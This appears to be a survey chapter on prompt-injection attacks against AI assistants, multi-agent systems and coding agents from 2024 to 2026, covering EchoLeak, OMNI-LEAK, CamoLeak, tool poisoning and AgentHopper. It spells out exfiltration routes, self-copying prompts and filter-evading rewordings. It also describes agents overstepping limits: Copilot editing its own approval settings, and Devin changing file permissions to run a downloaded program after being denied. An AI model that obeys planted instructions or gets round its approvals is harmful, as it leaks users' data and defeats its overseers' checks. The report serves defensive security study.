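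The benefit of self-copying depended on how much of the message history the agents could see. When every agent saw the full history, the simpler injection also reached them all. For data theft, it did slightly better than the self-copying prompt once there were more than three agents, perhaps because agents made more mistakes when they had to copy a long prompt. When agents saw only part of the history, the simpler injection rarely got past the second agent. The self-copying prompt did get past it, but succeeded about 20 per cent less often than with full history, because the chain ended if any agent failed to pass the prompt on.

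GPT-3.5 resisted infection better overall, but largely because it was less able to carry out the injected instructions. Lee and Tiwari attribute only 9 per cent of the self-copying attack's failures against GPT-3.5 to the model ignoring the injected text, compared with 66 per cent for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 more often did nothing or produced an error. Once infected, GPT-4o carried out the attacker's task more accurately than GPT-3.5.

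In a second experiment, GPT-4o played the inhabitants of small towns, who talked to each other in random pairs. Each town had 10 to 50 inhabitants, one of whom began with the attacker's prompt in place of its normal instructions. All 10 inhabitants of the smallest town were infected after an average of 4.7 rounds, all 20 of the next after 6.3, and all 50 of the largest after about 11, so the time needed grew more slowly than the population. Infections rose quickly at first, then levelled off as fewer uninfected inhabitants remained.

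This spread depended on which memories each inhabitant recalled. Inhabitants recalled only three at a time, chosen partly by an importance score from 1 to 10 that the model assigned. GPT-4o gave the malicious prompt an average score of 1.94, and the infection died out after three rounds. When the researchers added a sentence asking for the top score, GPT-4o gave the prompt a 10 every time, and it spread throughout the town.

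The experiments involved no commercial product, and the researchers kept their prompts off public websites. Labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it reduced the attack's success by only 5 per cent on its own, but it stopped every attack when the researchers also marked the agents' text with a special symbol. They had written those attacks by hand, and they warn that automatically generated ones might get through. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that, in a six-agent system tested against 14 attack routes, four design changes cut the success rate from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent.

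### OMNI-LEAK: theft despite access control

Prompt Infection left out an obvious safeguard, which is to limit an agent's access to data the current user may see. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) included this safeguard in a system built around an orchestrator, an agent that divides up a request and passes the parts to specialised agents. One of these queried a staff database and another sent email. The database had a public table and a private one with social security numbers, and the database agent could open the private table only for a user with the right privileges.

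An attacker without those privileges gains nothing by questioning the system directly, so Naik and colleagues planted instructions in a department name in the public table. When a privileged user asked a routine question, such as which department Mark worked in, the database agent read the planted text and fetched the social security numbers. It then told the orchestrator to have them emailed to the attacker, and the email agent sent them. The access control worked as designed, because the user whose request triggered the theft was entitled to the data.

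The researchers ran 3,000 trials per model. They tested ten attacks, each in one version that used knowledge of the database's structure and one that didn't. A trial counted as a success only if the right data reached the right address. The table gives the average number of user queries per successful theft, with ranges across three database sizes.

| Model | Attacker knows the structure | Attacker does not |
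|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 for the smallest database, otherwise no theft | no theft |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no theft | no theft |

Hiding the database's structure slowed the attacks but did not stop them on the three weakest models. A larger database gave no consistent protection either. All five models date from 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

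Combining models exposed a weakness that tests of single agents would miss. Claude Sonnet 4 had resisted every attack when it ran the whole system. When it served only as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the other agents, a theft succeeded once in every 6 to 16 queries. GPT-4.1 mini had rephrased the planted instruction before passing it on, and the new wording showed the orchestrator no sign of an attack. When the models swapped roles, thefts were rare or absent. The choice of model for the agent that first reads outside text may therefore affect security more than the choice of orchestrator.

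Claude Sonnet 4 on its own was also vulnerable in a version without the email agent. The planted text asked it to copy the private data into the public table, and it sometimes complied, at a rate of at most one in 78 queries. Naik and colleagues suggest that its training against phishing may have made it wary of unfamiliar email addresses in particular.

They also warn that a low success rate can be misleading. They calculate that at one theft per 500 queries, a company of 100 people could lose the data within five days. That assumes each person makes one query a day, has access to the private table and happens to retrieve the planted text. A real attack might take much longer, but it would require no further work from the attacker.

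### Freysa: a $47,000 contest

The attacks above were research demonstrations. In November 2024, an AI agent called Freysa, which controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, gave away real money in a public contest that invited participants to manipulate it. On the 482nd attempt, a participant posed as an administrator, misrepresented what the agent's tools did and got it to transfer 13.19 ether, worth about $47,000.

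Brodt and colleagues describe this as the first real-world financial impact of promptware, their term for prompts that act as malware. The winner took real money, but the organisers had invited people to try, so the case is poor evidence of criminal use. The winner typed messages to an agent that had permission to make payments, and used none of the year's new techniques.

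## 2025 and 2026: theft of mail, files and records through AI assistants

By mid-2024, more than 10,000 businesses were using Microsoft 365 Copilot in their daily work, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Over the next two years, researchers found many ways to steal data through this and other AI assistants, and vendors fixed most of them before any known harm. The one mass theft from an AI product's customers in this period relied on stolen credentials instead.

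### The lethal trifecta

An agent is exposed to this kind of theft if it has access to private data, reads content an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside world. Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*.

An AI assistant might be able to read a sales manager's inbox, search the company's contracts and send replies. If a customer hid a request for the prices a competitor pays in an email to the manager, the assistant could look up those prices and send them.

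Without access to the contracts, the assistant might still obey the email but would have no prices to send. But it also couldn't answer a customer's question about their own contract. The inbox also contains other customers' messages, so full protection would mean showing the assistant one email at a time.

The company could instead let the assistant read only text written by its own staff. The attacker's words would then not reach the model unless someone forwarded or pasted them, but the manager would have to read and sort all customer mail without help.

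Blocking every way for data to leave preserves more of the assistant's usefulness. It could still read customer mail and search the contracts, but it could only draft replies, and its answers could not load images or link to outside sites. The manager would have to read each draft carefully, because a planted instruction could still distort a summary or put the competitor's prices into a reply.

Willison lists 17 cases between April 2023 and June 2025 and reports that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, mostly by blocking the route by which data could leave. People who connect tools from different makers have no vendor to do this for them. He warns that MCP encourages such combinations, and that a single tool can supply all three elements.

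### EchoLeak: from a stranger's email to an outside server

Five days before Willison's post, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists as CVE-2025-32711. Copilot answers employees' questions using their mailboxes, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Outsiders cannot query Copilot, but Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how Aim's researchers could extract data by sending an employee one email.

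The email first had to pass a classifier that Microsoft had trained to detect prompt injections. The researchers addressed their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot, so the classifier let the email through. Ravia notes that good training data for such classifiers is scarce, while an injection can be about almost any topic and in almost any tone or language. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft has since begun to strip embedded images and some links from outside content.

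The email then stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about something else. Search systems of this kind commonly convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then return the passages closest in meaning to the question. A short email would match few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one with sections on common office topics, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each. A routine question about leave could then retrieve a passage containing them.

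At this stage, Copilot placed a stranger's email and the company's own documents in the same context window, with no barrier between them. Microsoft's fixes reportedly included an option to exclude external messages from some answers, which deprives Copilot of some relevant information.

Next, the instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive information in the context window, which could include earlier messages in the chat and any file or email that Copilot had fetched. The access controls did not prevent this, because the employee was entitled to see all of it. Ravia calls the failure an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source directs the model to trusted data without the user's consent. Excluding outside messages from the material used to produce the answer also prevents this, because the instructions are then never in the same context window as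 the data.

The researchers had to defeat two more safeguards to get the data out. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed a less common Markdown format that puts the web address on a separate line. An employee would still have had to click the link, so the researchers used an image, which the browser loads automatically. Microsoft's content security policy blocked images from unknown addresses but allowed Microsoft's own services, including a Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams passed the data to the attacker's server. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer did not cite it as a source.

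Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft completed a fix on its own servers in May, and customers did not have to do anything. Microsoft said no customers were affected. It rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application. The employee had to ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email, but did not have to open it or follow a link. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a production system, but that overlooks Rehberger's 2023 Bing Chat demonstration. Willison described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. It was new in the number of safeguards a single unsolicited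 email could get past.

Reddy and Gujral also assessed which defences would have stopped the attack, though they ran no experiments. They expected that strictly limiting the addresses a browser may contact would prevent the automatic leak, and that asking a person to approve the use of outside content would too. They did not expect labels around outside text to be enough on their own.

### Web forms, documents, invitations and links

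Researchers found similar weaknesses in products from several other companies. Noma Security found ForcedLeak in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents, and GeminiJack in Google's Gemini Enterprise. Radware found ZombieAgent in ChatGPT, and Varonis found Reprompt in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked three Google assistants that run on Gemini models.

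| Attack | Entry point | Data within reach | Way out | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Web form for sales enquiries | Customer and sales records | Image at a trusted address whose registration had expired | Salesforce recovered the address and restricted where agents can send output |
| GeminiJack | Shared document, email or calendar entry | Mail, calendars and documents | Image on the attacker's server | Google patched the affected products |
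| ZombieAgent | Email or shared file | Connected mail and files | Web addresses that ChatGPT opened | OpenAI fixed it in December 2025 |
| Reprompt | Link that opened Copilot with a prompt already written | Chat history, memory and personal details | Web addresses that Copilot fetched | Microsoft patched it in January 2026 |
| Calendar invitations | Title of an invitation | Mail, meetings, location and live video | Phone's browser or a Zoom call | Google added confirmations, address checks and injection detectors |

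ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* reports that the form's description field accepted up to 42,000 characters, which left ample room for hidden instructions. When an employee asked Agentforce about the enquiry, the agent followed those instructions, looked up customer records and wrote them into an image address. Salesforce's content security policy still trusted an expired domain, which an attacker could take over to receive the data. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Salesforce regained the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

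GeminiJack did not need a trusted domain. TechNadu quotes Noma's Sasi Levi as saying that Google did not filter image tags from the assistant's output, and that the researchers had taken lengthy emails. The attack began when an employee ran a routine search that retrieved the planted text, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*.

Image filters and browser policies do not help when the assistant itself opens web pages. ShadowLeak, an earlier attack from 2025, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which browses the web and can search a connected Gmail account. Hidden text in an email made Deep Research find sensitive messages, add their contents to an attacker's web address and open it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser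 and the employer's monitoring tools might have no record of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August.

OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from adding data to the addresses it opened. In January 2026 Radware reported that ZombieAgent had got around this restriction. The attacker supplied complete addresses in advance, each representing one character, so ChatGPT could spell out the stolen text by opening them in the right order, without altering any.

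The Reprompt attack began with a link to Microsoft's genuine Copilot site. The link contained the attacker's prompt, which Copilot ran as if the user had typed it. The attack therefore does not fit neatly into either direct or indirect injection, and training a model to rank user messages above web content would not have helped.

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) explains that Copilot's protection against leaks covered only the first web request in a task, so a second request could carry data out. The attacker's server could then reply to each request with another question, based on the data it had already received. Inspecting the original link would not have revealed what data the attacker wanted. The exchange continued even if the user closed the tab. Business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot were not affected.

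### What a calendar invitation could do

Nassi and colleagues tested whether an attack on the assistant could reach other applications and devices. They put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, which entered the context window when a user asked about upcoming meetings. Google had tried to contain such attacks by dividing the assistant into specialised agents that only a central model could start. The calendar agent therefore could not operate the user's home devices. But the central model received the calendar agent's output, including the title.

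The planted instructions told the central model to wait until the user said something like "thank you" and then act. In recorded demonstrations, Gemini turned on a boiler, opened windows and deleted a calendar event. On Android phones it could also open a web page that sent information to an attacker's server, or start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user. Brodt and colleagues classify the Zoom variant as spyware with retrieval-dependent persistence.

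The study covers 14 attacks and rates 73 per cent of the threats it analyses as high to critical risk. Each rating combines the potential harm with a likelihood score. That score is the average of six marks from 0 to 3, for the equipment, expertise and preparation an attacker needs, the knowledge required about the target, the opportunity to attack and the action required from the victim. Most of the attacks get marks of 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, which average 2.5 and count as "very likely". The likelihood score measures how easy an attack is, not how often criminals attempt one.

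Google Calendar can also be set to show invitations only from known senders, or only after the user responds to them, which would have made some victims harder to reach. The researchers expect most people to keep the default setting, and a spouse, colleague or former friend would often count as a known sender anyway.

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google's published response called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had demonstrated them on live products using their own accounts. Google added protections before the study appeared. The researchers estimated that countermeasures could reduce the remaining risk to between very low and medium.

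### Silent Egress: measuring how often an agent leaks

Disclosures of this kind show that an attack can work but rarely how often it does. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (February 2026) measured how often an attack succeeded against a small agent. The agent automatically fetched any web page a user mentioned and added its title, description and text to the context window. The researchers also put sensitive data, such as an invented access key, in the context window. The user always asked for a summary of the page, and the page contained an instruction to send the data to a server the researchers controlled.

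The researchers placed the instruction in the page's title, description, main text or the text of a link. The agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and the instruction told it to send the secret whole or in four pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs, all on Qwen2.5, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters.

The agent sent at least one request to the researchers' server in 423 runs (88.1 per cent), and none in 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95 per cent of the successful attacks, the agent's written answer showed no sign of the leak, so a safety check that examined only the answer would have missed it.

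The position of the instruction made little difference when the agent had to send the secret whole. On average, 99 per cent of those runs produced a request to the server. Dividing the secret was harder for the model, and the average fell to 77 per cent. It also made the theft harder to spot, because recognisable sensitive data appeared in the first request in 26.3 per cent of runs, compared with 96.7 per cent when the agent had to send the secret whole.

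When the secret was divided, the paper gives a figure of 15.8 per cent for sensitive data appearing anywhere in the first three requests, which is lower than its figure for the first request alone. This is impossible by the paper's own definition, because the first three requests include the first. Its figures for how much of a divided secret leaked are therefore doubtful.

Lan and colleagues then tested defences in one configuration that leaked every time without protection, running each defence 30 times. A system prompt that forbade the agent to obey web content reduced the leak rate to 67 per cent. Tagging the content as untrusted had no effect alone, but combining the two measures reduced the rate to 57 per cent. A rule in the application's code that allowed requests only to approved addresses blocked every leak, although the agent attempted one in every run.

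Tests of two filters that searched outgoing requests for secrets also ended with no leaks. The agent made far fewer attempts in those tests, and in one case none. These results are harder to interpret, because a filter that acts after the model has produced a request should not change how many requests the model produces.

The conditions favoured the attacker because the secret was already in the context window, the system prompt contained little beyond instructions for using tools, and the model was small. The researchers suggest that more capable models might leak more often because they follow instructions better, but they did not test this. In the OMNI-LEAK experiments, GPT-4.1 mini leaked far more often than the stronger Claude Sonnet 4, which is some evidence against the suggestion.

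The attacker's server in this test was also not on the list of approved addresses. In EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, the data left through addresses the vendors had approved. Such a list protects data only if no approved site can forward the data elsewhere or come under an attacker's control.

### New findings in the summer of 2026

More one-click attacks followed Reprompt. In June 2026, Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, this time in the business version of Copilot. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes how the attack combined a prompt injection with two conventional web flaws: a timing error in the code that cleaned Copilot's answers, and a Bing service that attackers could use to contact other servers. The attack could expose emails, calendar data and files.

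Assessors rated the flaw's severity differently, partly because they disagreed about whether the victim had to do anything. Microsoft judged that the victim did and scored it 6.5, while the National Vulnerability Database judged that no interaction was needed and scored it 7.5, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026). Varonis called it critical. Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

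On 7 August Varonis published details of RovoBlast, a flaw in Rovo, an assistant from the software company Atlassian. Rovo can search Atlassian's own products and connected services such as Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* reports that a link placed instructions in the victim's session and Rovo's browsing agent sent the data out. Atlassian has fixed this flaw too.

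CoSnitch, another attack on Copilot Personal, followed eleven days later. The victim again clicked a link, and the prompt inside it could make Copilot search connected mail, calendars and files and send the results to an outside server. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports that the researchers found part of the route by asking Copilot why such an attack was impossible. In its explanations, Copilot mentioned an undocumented setting that made the attack work. A separate weakness let a web page plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory.

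Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped patches on 18 August 2026. The company has seen no evidence that anyone used the flaw in a real attack.

An attack on Grok, xAI's assistant, still worked when researchers made it public that month. The attacker hid instructions in encrypted text on a web page. Filters that only read the page could not recognise the instructions, but Grok could decrypt and follow them when a user asked for a summary. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), Grok then sent the user's chats and other personal information to the attacker.

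According to *Grok chat history leak* (2026), Adversa AI reported the problem to xAI in June and could still reproduce it on 19 August. Adversa also used the technique as a jailbreak against Gemini, but the success rate there had fallen sharply since June.

### What mass theft has relied on

An attack on an assistant usually exposes only the data that one user's assistant can reach. Nassi and colleagues point out that sending the same invitation to more people takes little extra effort, but there is no public record of anyone using these techniques to collect data from hundreds of companies. The largest figures associated with AI products come from incidents with other causes.

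In August 2025, attackers copied data from more than 700 organisations that used Drift, Salesloft's AI chat product for company websites. Many customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts to exchange sales information. These connections use OAuth tokens, credentials that let one application access another without the customer's password. The attackers stole the tokens and used them to query the Salesforce accounts directly. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that the attackers then searched the copied records for passwords and access keys.

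Nobody has reported that the attackers manipulated Drift's model. The theft was so large because one supplier held tokens for hundreds of customers, and a supplier of any other connected software could have created the same risk.

Xcitium's *The Hidden Vulnerability* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent gained full access within two hours to the database of Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform. The breach exposed more than 46 million chat messages and 700,000 files, but it was security research rather than a known criminal theft. The agent got in through SQL injection, although Xcitium, which sells security products, presents the case as evidence of a new danger in the "prompt layer".

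Lilli's software had inserted data field names from incoming requests directly into database commands. Parameterised queries, the usual defence, would not have been enough to prevent this, because their placeholders protect values and cannot stand in for field names. Developers have to check those names against a fixed list.

An AI agent carried out the intrusion, but it did not get in by manipulating Lilli's model. Once inside, an intruder who can change the database that stores a platform's system prompts could rewrite them to alter the advice employees receive. Xcitium raises this possibility but does not report that it happened.

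Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, had a different weakness, which Manifold Security published in July 2026. The extension has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that it did not check whether a click was real. Any other extension in the same browser could fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking.

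The forged click started a task that Anthropic had built into the product, and the error was in the code that accepted the click. The attack did not depend on misleading the model with planted text, so a model trained to ignore every injected instruction would still have run the task. The attacker first needed a malicious extension in the victim's browser, and then a way to collect what Claude had read.

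## 2025: coding agents and tool connectors turn injected text into running code

The assistants that leaked mail and files could search and send data, but few could run programs. A coding agent can run them because it writes and tests software for a developer, which involves editing files, using a terminal and installing other people's code. An attacker whose text controls such an agent can reach the fourth step of escalation, execution of code, with the tools the agent already has. The agent also works under the developer's account, which often holds keys to private code and cloud services.

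Strangers write much of what a coding agent reads. On GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, anyone with an account can report a problem in an issue or propose a change in a pull request. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes agents that sort new issues, review pull requests, run commands in build pipelines and write changes themselves. These agents commonly hold a credential for the project. GitHub also lets people put comments in a page's raw text that don't appear on the displayed page. Most agents receive the raw text, so a maintainer's agent may read text that the maintainer doesn't see.

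### How Copilot could switch off its own approvals

GitHub Copilot has an agent mode in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. When a developer asks a question, the editor sends the model the question, relevant files and a definition of every available tool. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes user confirmation as the primary defence against injected instructions. The editor asks before running sensitive tools, such as terminal commands, but runs some others automatically because approving every call would be tedious.

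The flaw known as CVE-2025-53773 let an attacker remove this defence. Rehberger explains how in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*. Copilot could create and edit files in the project folder without asking, and it saved each edit to disk at once. The same folder could hold the editor's settings for that project, and one setting turned off all confirmations. The setting was experimental, but ordinary copies of VS Code included it. The attack took four steps:

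1. The developer asks Copilot about a source file, web page or issue that contains the attacker's instructions.
2. Copilot changes the setting, which needs no approval because it is only a file edit.
3. VS Code applies the change immediately and stops asking for confirmation.
4. Copilot runs the attacker's command in the terminal.

Rehberger's command opened the calculator, a common, harmless way to show that an attacker can run any program. In another demonstration, Copilot downloaded malware that connected the machine to his server. He also hid the instructions in invisible characters, but that version was unreliable and models often refused it.

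The weakness was in the design of the permissions. Copilot needed to edit files, but it could also edit the setting that controlled when it needed the user's approval. An approval protects the user only if the agent cannot change when it applies. The same reasoning covers any file that another program will act on. Rehberger found that Copilot could also edit a file of automated tasks, add MCP servers, and overwrite the settings of other agents working in the same folder.

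GitHub's own review found a related problem. The editor applied each change to the file before the user chose to keep or undo it. GitHub's researcher wrote an issue that made Copilot alter the command for starting an MCP server, and VS Code reloaded the settings and ran the new command before the researcher could review the edit. In two other tests, Copilot sent a GitHub credential to an outside site without the user's approval. One of these attacks worked because the editor looked for a trusted name anywhere in a web address instead of checking which site the address led to.

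Rehberger reported CVE-2025-53773 on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in its August security update. Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk also found it independently. GitHub reports that VS Code now stops the agent from editing files outside the project, and that it was adding a mandatory confirmation for edits to sensitive files such as settings. On 13 August, the US cyber security agency CISA listed no exploitation of the flaw, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025). Amp, another coding agent, had the same kind of flaw as Copilot, according to Willison's *The Summer of Johann*.

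### CurXecute, AgentFlayer, CamoLeak and Devin

Researchers published four more attacks on coding tools between August and October 2025. Each used a different source of text, and only two ran the attacker's code.

| Attack | Source of the text | Permission abused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CurXecute, on Cursor | Message in a public Slack channel | Writing a settings file that starts programs | Attacker's command runs on the developer's machine |
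| AgentFlayer, on Cursor | Support email that becomes a Jira ticket | Reading local files and contacting outside sites | Theft of access keys |
| CamoLeak, on Copilot Chat | Hidden comment in a pull request | Reading the victim's private repositories | Theft of private code and security reports |
| Devin | GitHub issue that links to a web page | Downloading and running programs unattended | Attacker controls Devin's machine |

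Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. In the CurXecute attack, a developer had connected it to Slack through an MCP server and asked about messages there. An attacker's message caused the agent to add an entry to Cursor's list of MCP servers. Each entry contains a command, which Cursor ran as soon as the entry was added. Abu (2025), in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*, reports that the command ran even if the developer then rejected the edit. GCVE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025) describes a narrower flaw, in which the attack worked only if the settings file did not already exist, because Cursor required approval to change such a file but not to create one. Abu's team reported the flaw on 7 July, and Cursor merged a patch the next day.

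CurXecute and CVE-2025-53773 both bypassed an approval step that the user had left on. In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the user had turned approval off by running Cursor in auto-run mode, which lets the agent act without asking. Zenity Labs considers this a common choice because approving every call is exhausting. Many companies automatically copy support emails into Jira, a system for tracking work, so an outsider can write a ticket that a developer later asks Cursor to handle. The agent refused a ticket that asked for access keys, but complied when the researchers reworded the request without mentioning keys.

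In a second test, Cursor found dummy cloud credentials outside the project, although the researchers had switched on its External-File Protection setting. They had turned auto-run off as a precaution, so Cursor stopped before sending the credentials. Cursor's developers replied that this was a known issue and advised users to connect only servers that read trusted content. This advice would exclude any ticket system that accepts mail from customers. *Pwn the Enterprise* reports that the researchers found hundreds of mailboxes that open Jira tickets automatically.

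Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes an attack that reached only the third step, sending out private data. A researcher put a hidden comment in a pull request. When someone else asked Copilot Chat to explain the pull request, Copilot followed the comment's instructions, using that person's access to private repositories. GitHub's content security policy blocked images from outside addresses, but GitHub also ran a proxy that fetched outside images for project pages. The proxy accepted only addresses that GitHub had signed, which should have stopped an attacker from adding stolen data to them.

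The researcher therefore obtained a signed address for every letter and symbol in advance. Copilot spelled out the private text as a row of invisible images, and the order of the image requests revealed the text to the researcher's server. ZombieAgent, the attack on ChatGPT that Radware published in January 2026, used the same idea. GitHub removed images from Copilot Chat on 14 August, and the Copilot attack became public on 8 October, according to the OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025).

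Cognition's Devin worked unattended on its own cloud machine, with no approval step, and users could give it tasks through Slack. Rehberger's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, published on Embrace The Red, describes a GitHub issue that mentioned a support tool and linked to his site. Devin followed the link, downloaded a program and tried to run it. When the machine denied permission, Devin changed the file's permissions and tried again. The program then gave Rehberger remote control of the machine. Devin often stopped the program soon after, but Rehberger had prepared commands that could copy secrets within milliseconds.

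Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* lists other ways Rehberger found to leak data from Devin. *AI Kill Chain in Action*, also from Embrace The Red, reports that another of Devin's tools could publish local files or services on the internet without human approval. Rehberger told Cognition about the first attack on 6 April 2025. The company acknowledged the report but had not answered his questions about a fix more than 120 days later.

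### A backdoor in a proposed change

In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits attacked the Copilot coding agent, which runs on GitHub's servers rather than a developer's machine. When a maintainer assigns the agent an issue, it writes a pull request. In a test project, Trail of Bits filed an issue that looked like an ordinary request but contained hidden instructions. Copilot's pull request did what the visible text asked and also added a backdoor, a concealed way for an attacker to run commands on any server that used the software.

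Copilot acted within its permissions when it read the issue and proposed a change, as the maintainer had asked. It could not add the change to the project itself, so the attack would succeed only if the maintainer accepted the change without noticing the backdoor. Trail of Bits made the backdoor harder to notice by placing the malicious part in a lock file, a long, automatically generated list of the exact packages a program uses, which reviewers often skip. The issue also looked harmless to the maintainer, because the hidden instructions appeared only in the text that Copilot received.

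An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 gives some idea of how closely people supervise agents. Willison reports that 1,053 paid developers each worked with a coding agent, and that one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. People usually read a pull request more carefully than a permission prompt, so this does not show how many maintainers would miss a backdoor. But the backdoor from Trail of Bits was hidden, so it would probably be harder to notice than the command.

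### Tool descriptions as instructions

In CurXecute, the Slack server worked as intended and delivered a message from an attacker. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that the server itself could be the attacker. Tool descriptions go into the context window along with the user's request, so the model receives the server's text before it calls any tool or opens any document.

Invariant Labs called the attack tool poisoning. In its example, the description of a tool for adding two numbers also contained instructions for the model to read a private key on the user's computer and include it when calling the tool. The user still received the sum they had asked for. Cursor showed an approval prompt, but it displayed a simplified version of the call, and the key was easy to miss.

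A malicious description can also change how the model uses tools from another server. Suppose a developer connects a mail server from a trusted company and a trivia server from a stranger. The trivia tool's description might contain an instruction to send all mail to the attacker's address. The model then calls the genuine mail tool with that address, and the mail server receives a valid request from an authorised user. The attack works even if nobody runs the trivia tool, so a security check that examines only the tools in use would miss it.

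Inspecting a server's tool descriptions at installation is not enough, because the server can change them later. Invariant Labs demonstrated this with a server that first offered a harmless tool, then supplied a new description that made the agent send the user's WhatsApp history to the attacker through a legitimate WhatsApp server. An application can prevent silent changes by recording the approved descriptions and asking the user again if they differ, but the user must still judge whether the original text is safe.

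Microsoft published its guidance, *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025), at the end of the month. According to GitHub, VS Code now asks the user to trust an MCP server before starting it, and asks again before running its tools. An approval request before the malicious tool runs would not stop its description from redirecting the mail tool, but the developer might notice the wrong address when approving the message.

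Attackers may not need the user to choose their tool. Yang and colleagues describe how an attacker can write a tool description that closely matches common requests, so that an agent searching a catalogue selects the attacker's tool over a legitimate one. Malicious skills and extensions raise the same problem because they also bring outside text or code into the agent.

MCP servers that aren't malicious are still a risk when they pass other people's text to an agent. Zenity Labs notes that Invariant Labs also used GitHub's own MCP server to leak data from private repositories. The agent followed instructions in a malicious issue in a public repository, and the user's credential gave it access to both public and private code.

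### AgentHopper: infection through repositories

While investigating CVE-2025-53773, Rehberger realised that an attacker who could run code through Copilot could also infect other projects. He built a demonstration, AgentHopper, and published it at the end of August 2025. A developer's agent reads an infected repository and follows its instructions, which exploit a flaw in the agent to run a program. The program looks for other repositories on the computer, adds the instructions to them, and uploads the changes under the developer's account. When a colleague downloads one of those repositories and opens it with a vulnerable agent, the process starts again.

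Each agent had different flaws, so Rehberger gave AgentHopper's instructions a separate branch for each one. An infection could then pass from a Copilot user to an Amp user. AgentHopper needed the model only to start on each machine, and an ordinary program did the copying. This avoids a weakness of Morris II, the worm for mail assistants, which often failed because the model did not reproduce its text.

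Rehberger ran AgentHopper only on his own test systems, and the vendors had already patched the flaws it used. He did not measure how fast it would spread. To spread in practice, it would need developers who could upload changes without review and colleagues who had not updated their agents. The Cline compromise went from an agent to other people's computers by a different route, in which a GitHub issue title led to a tampered release.

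### Attacks found on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo looked for attempted attacks outside the laboratory by searching about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI systems. Most of these items were from between August 2025 and September 2026. After reviewing thousands of candidates by hand, they found 2,281 cases of such text, but only 43 were attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items. Two thirds of the cases were projects passing messages to their own agents.

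Of the 43 attacks, 19 were in repositories belonging to large AI or technology companies. Nine of the 43 named the agent's actual tools or output fields, which suggests that the attackers had studied the project's workflow. In 19 attacks, the attackers tried to steal secrets; in 16, they tried to make the agent do some other work for them; and in eight, they tried to falsify its verdict on an issue or change. In one attempt to steal secrets, a July 2026 bug report to Google's Gemini CLI project contained a hidden command to copy the project's GitHub credential to a place where a later step might reveal it.

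Six of the attacks sent data to services that researchers commonly use to prove that an exploit works, so some may have been security research. Nakibly and Babo counted only hidden text, so their census omits attacks in visible text, including instructions in an issue's title. Their figures measure how often people try to hide instructions from maintainers, but not how often they succeed.

### Measured success rates in 2026

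To estimate how often the attacks would succeed, Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19 per cent of them. When the researchers removed the hidden comments before giving the text to the models, none of the models carried out any of the attacks.

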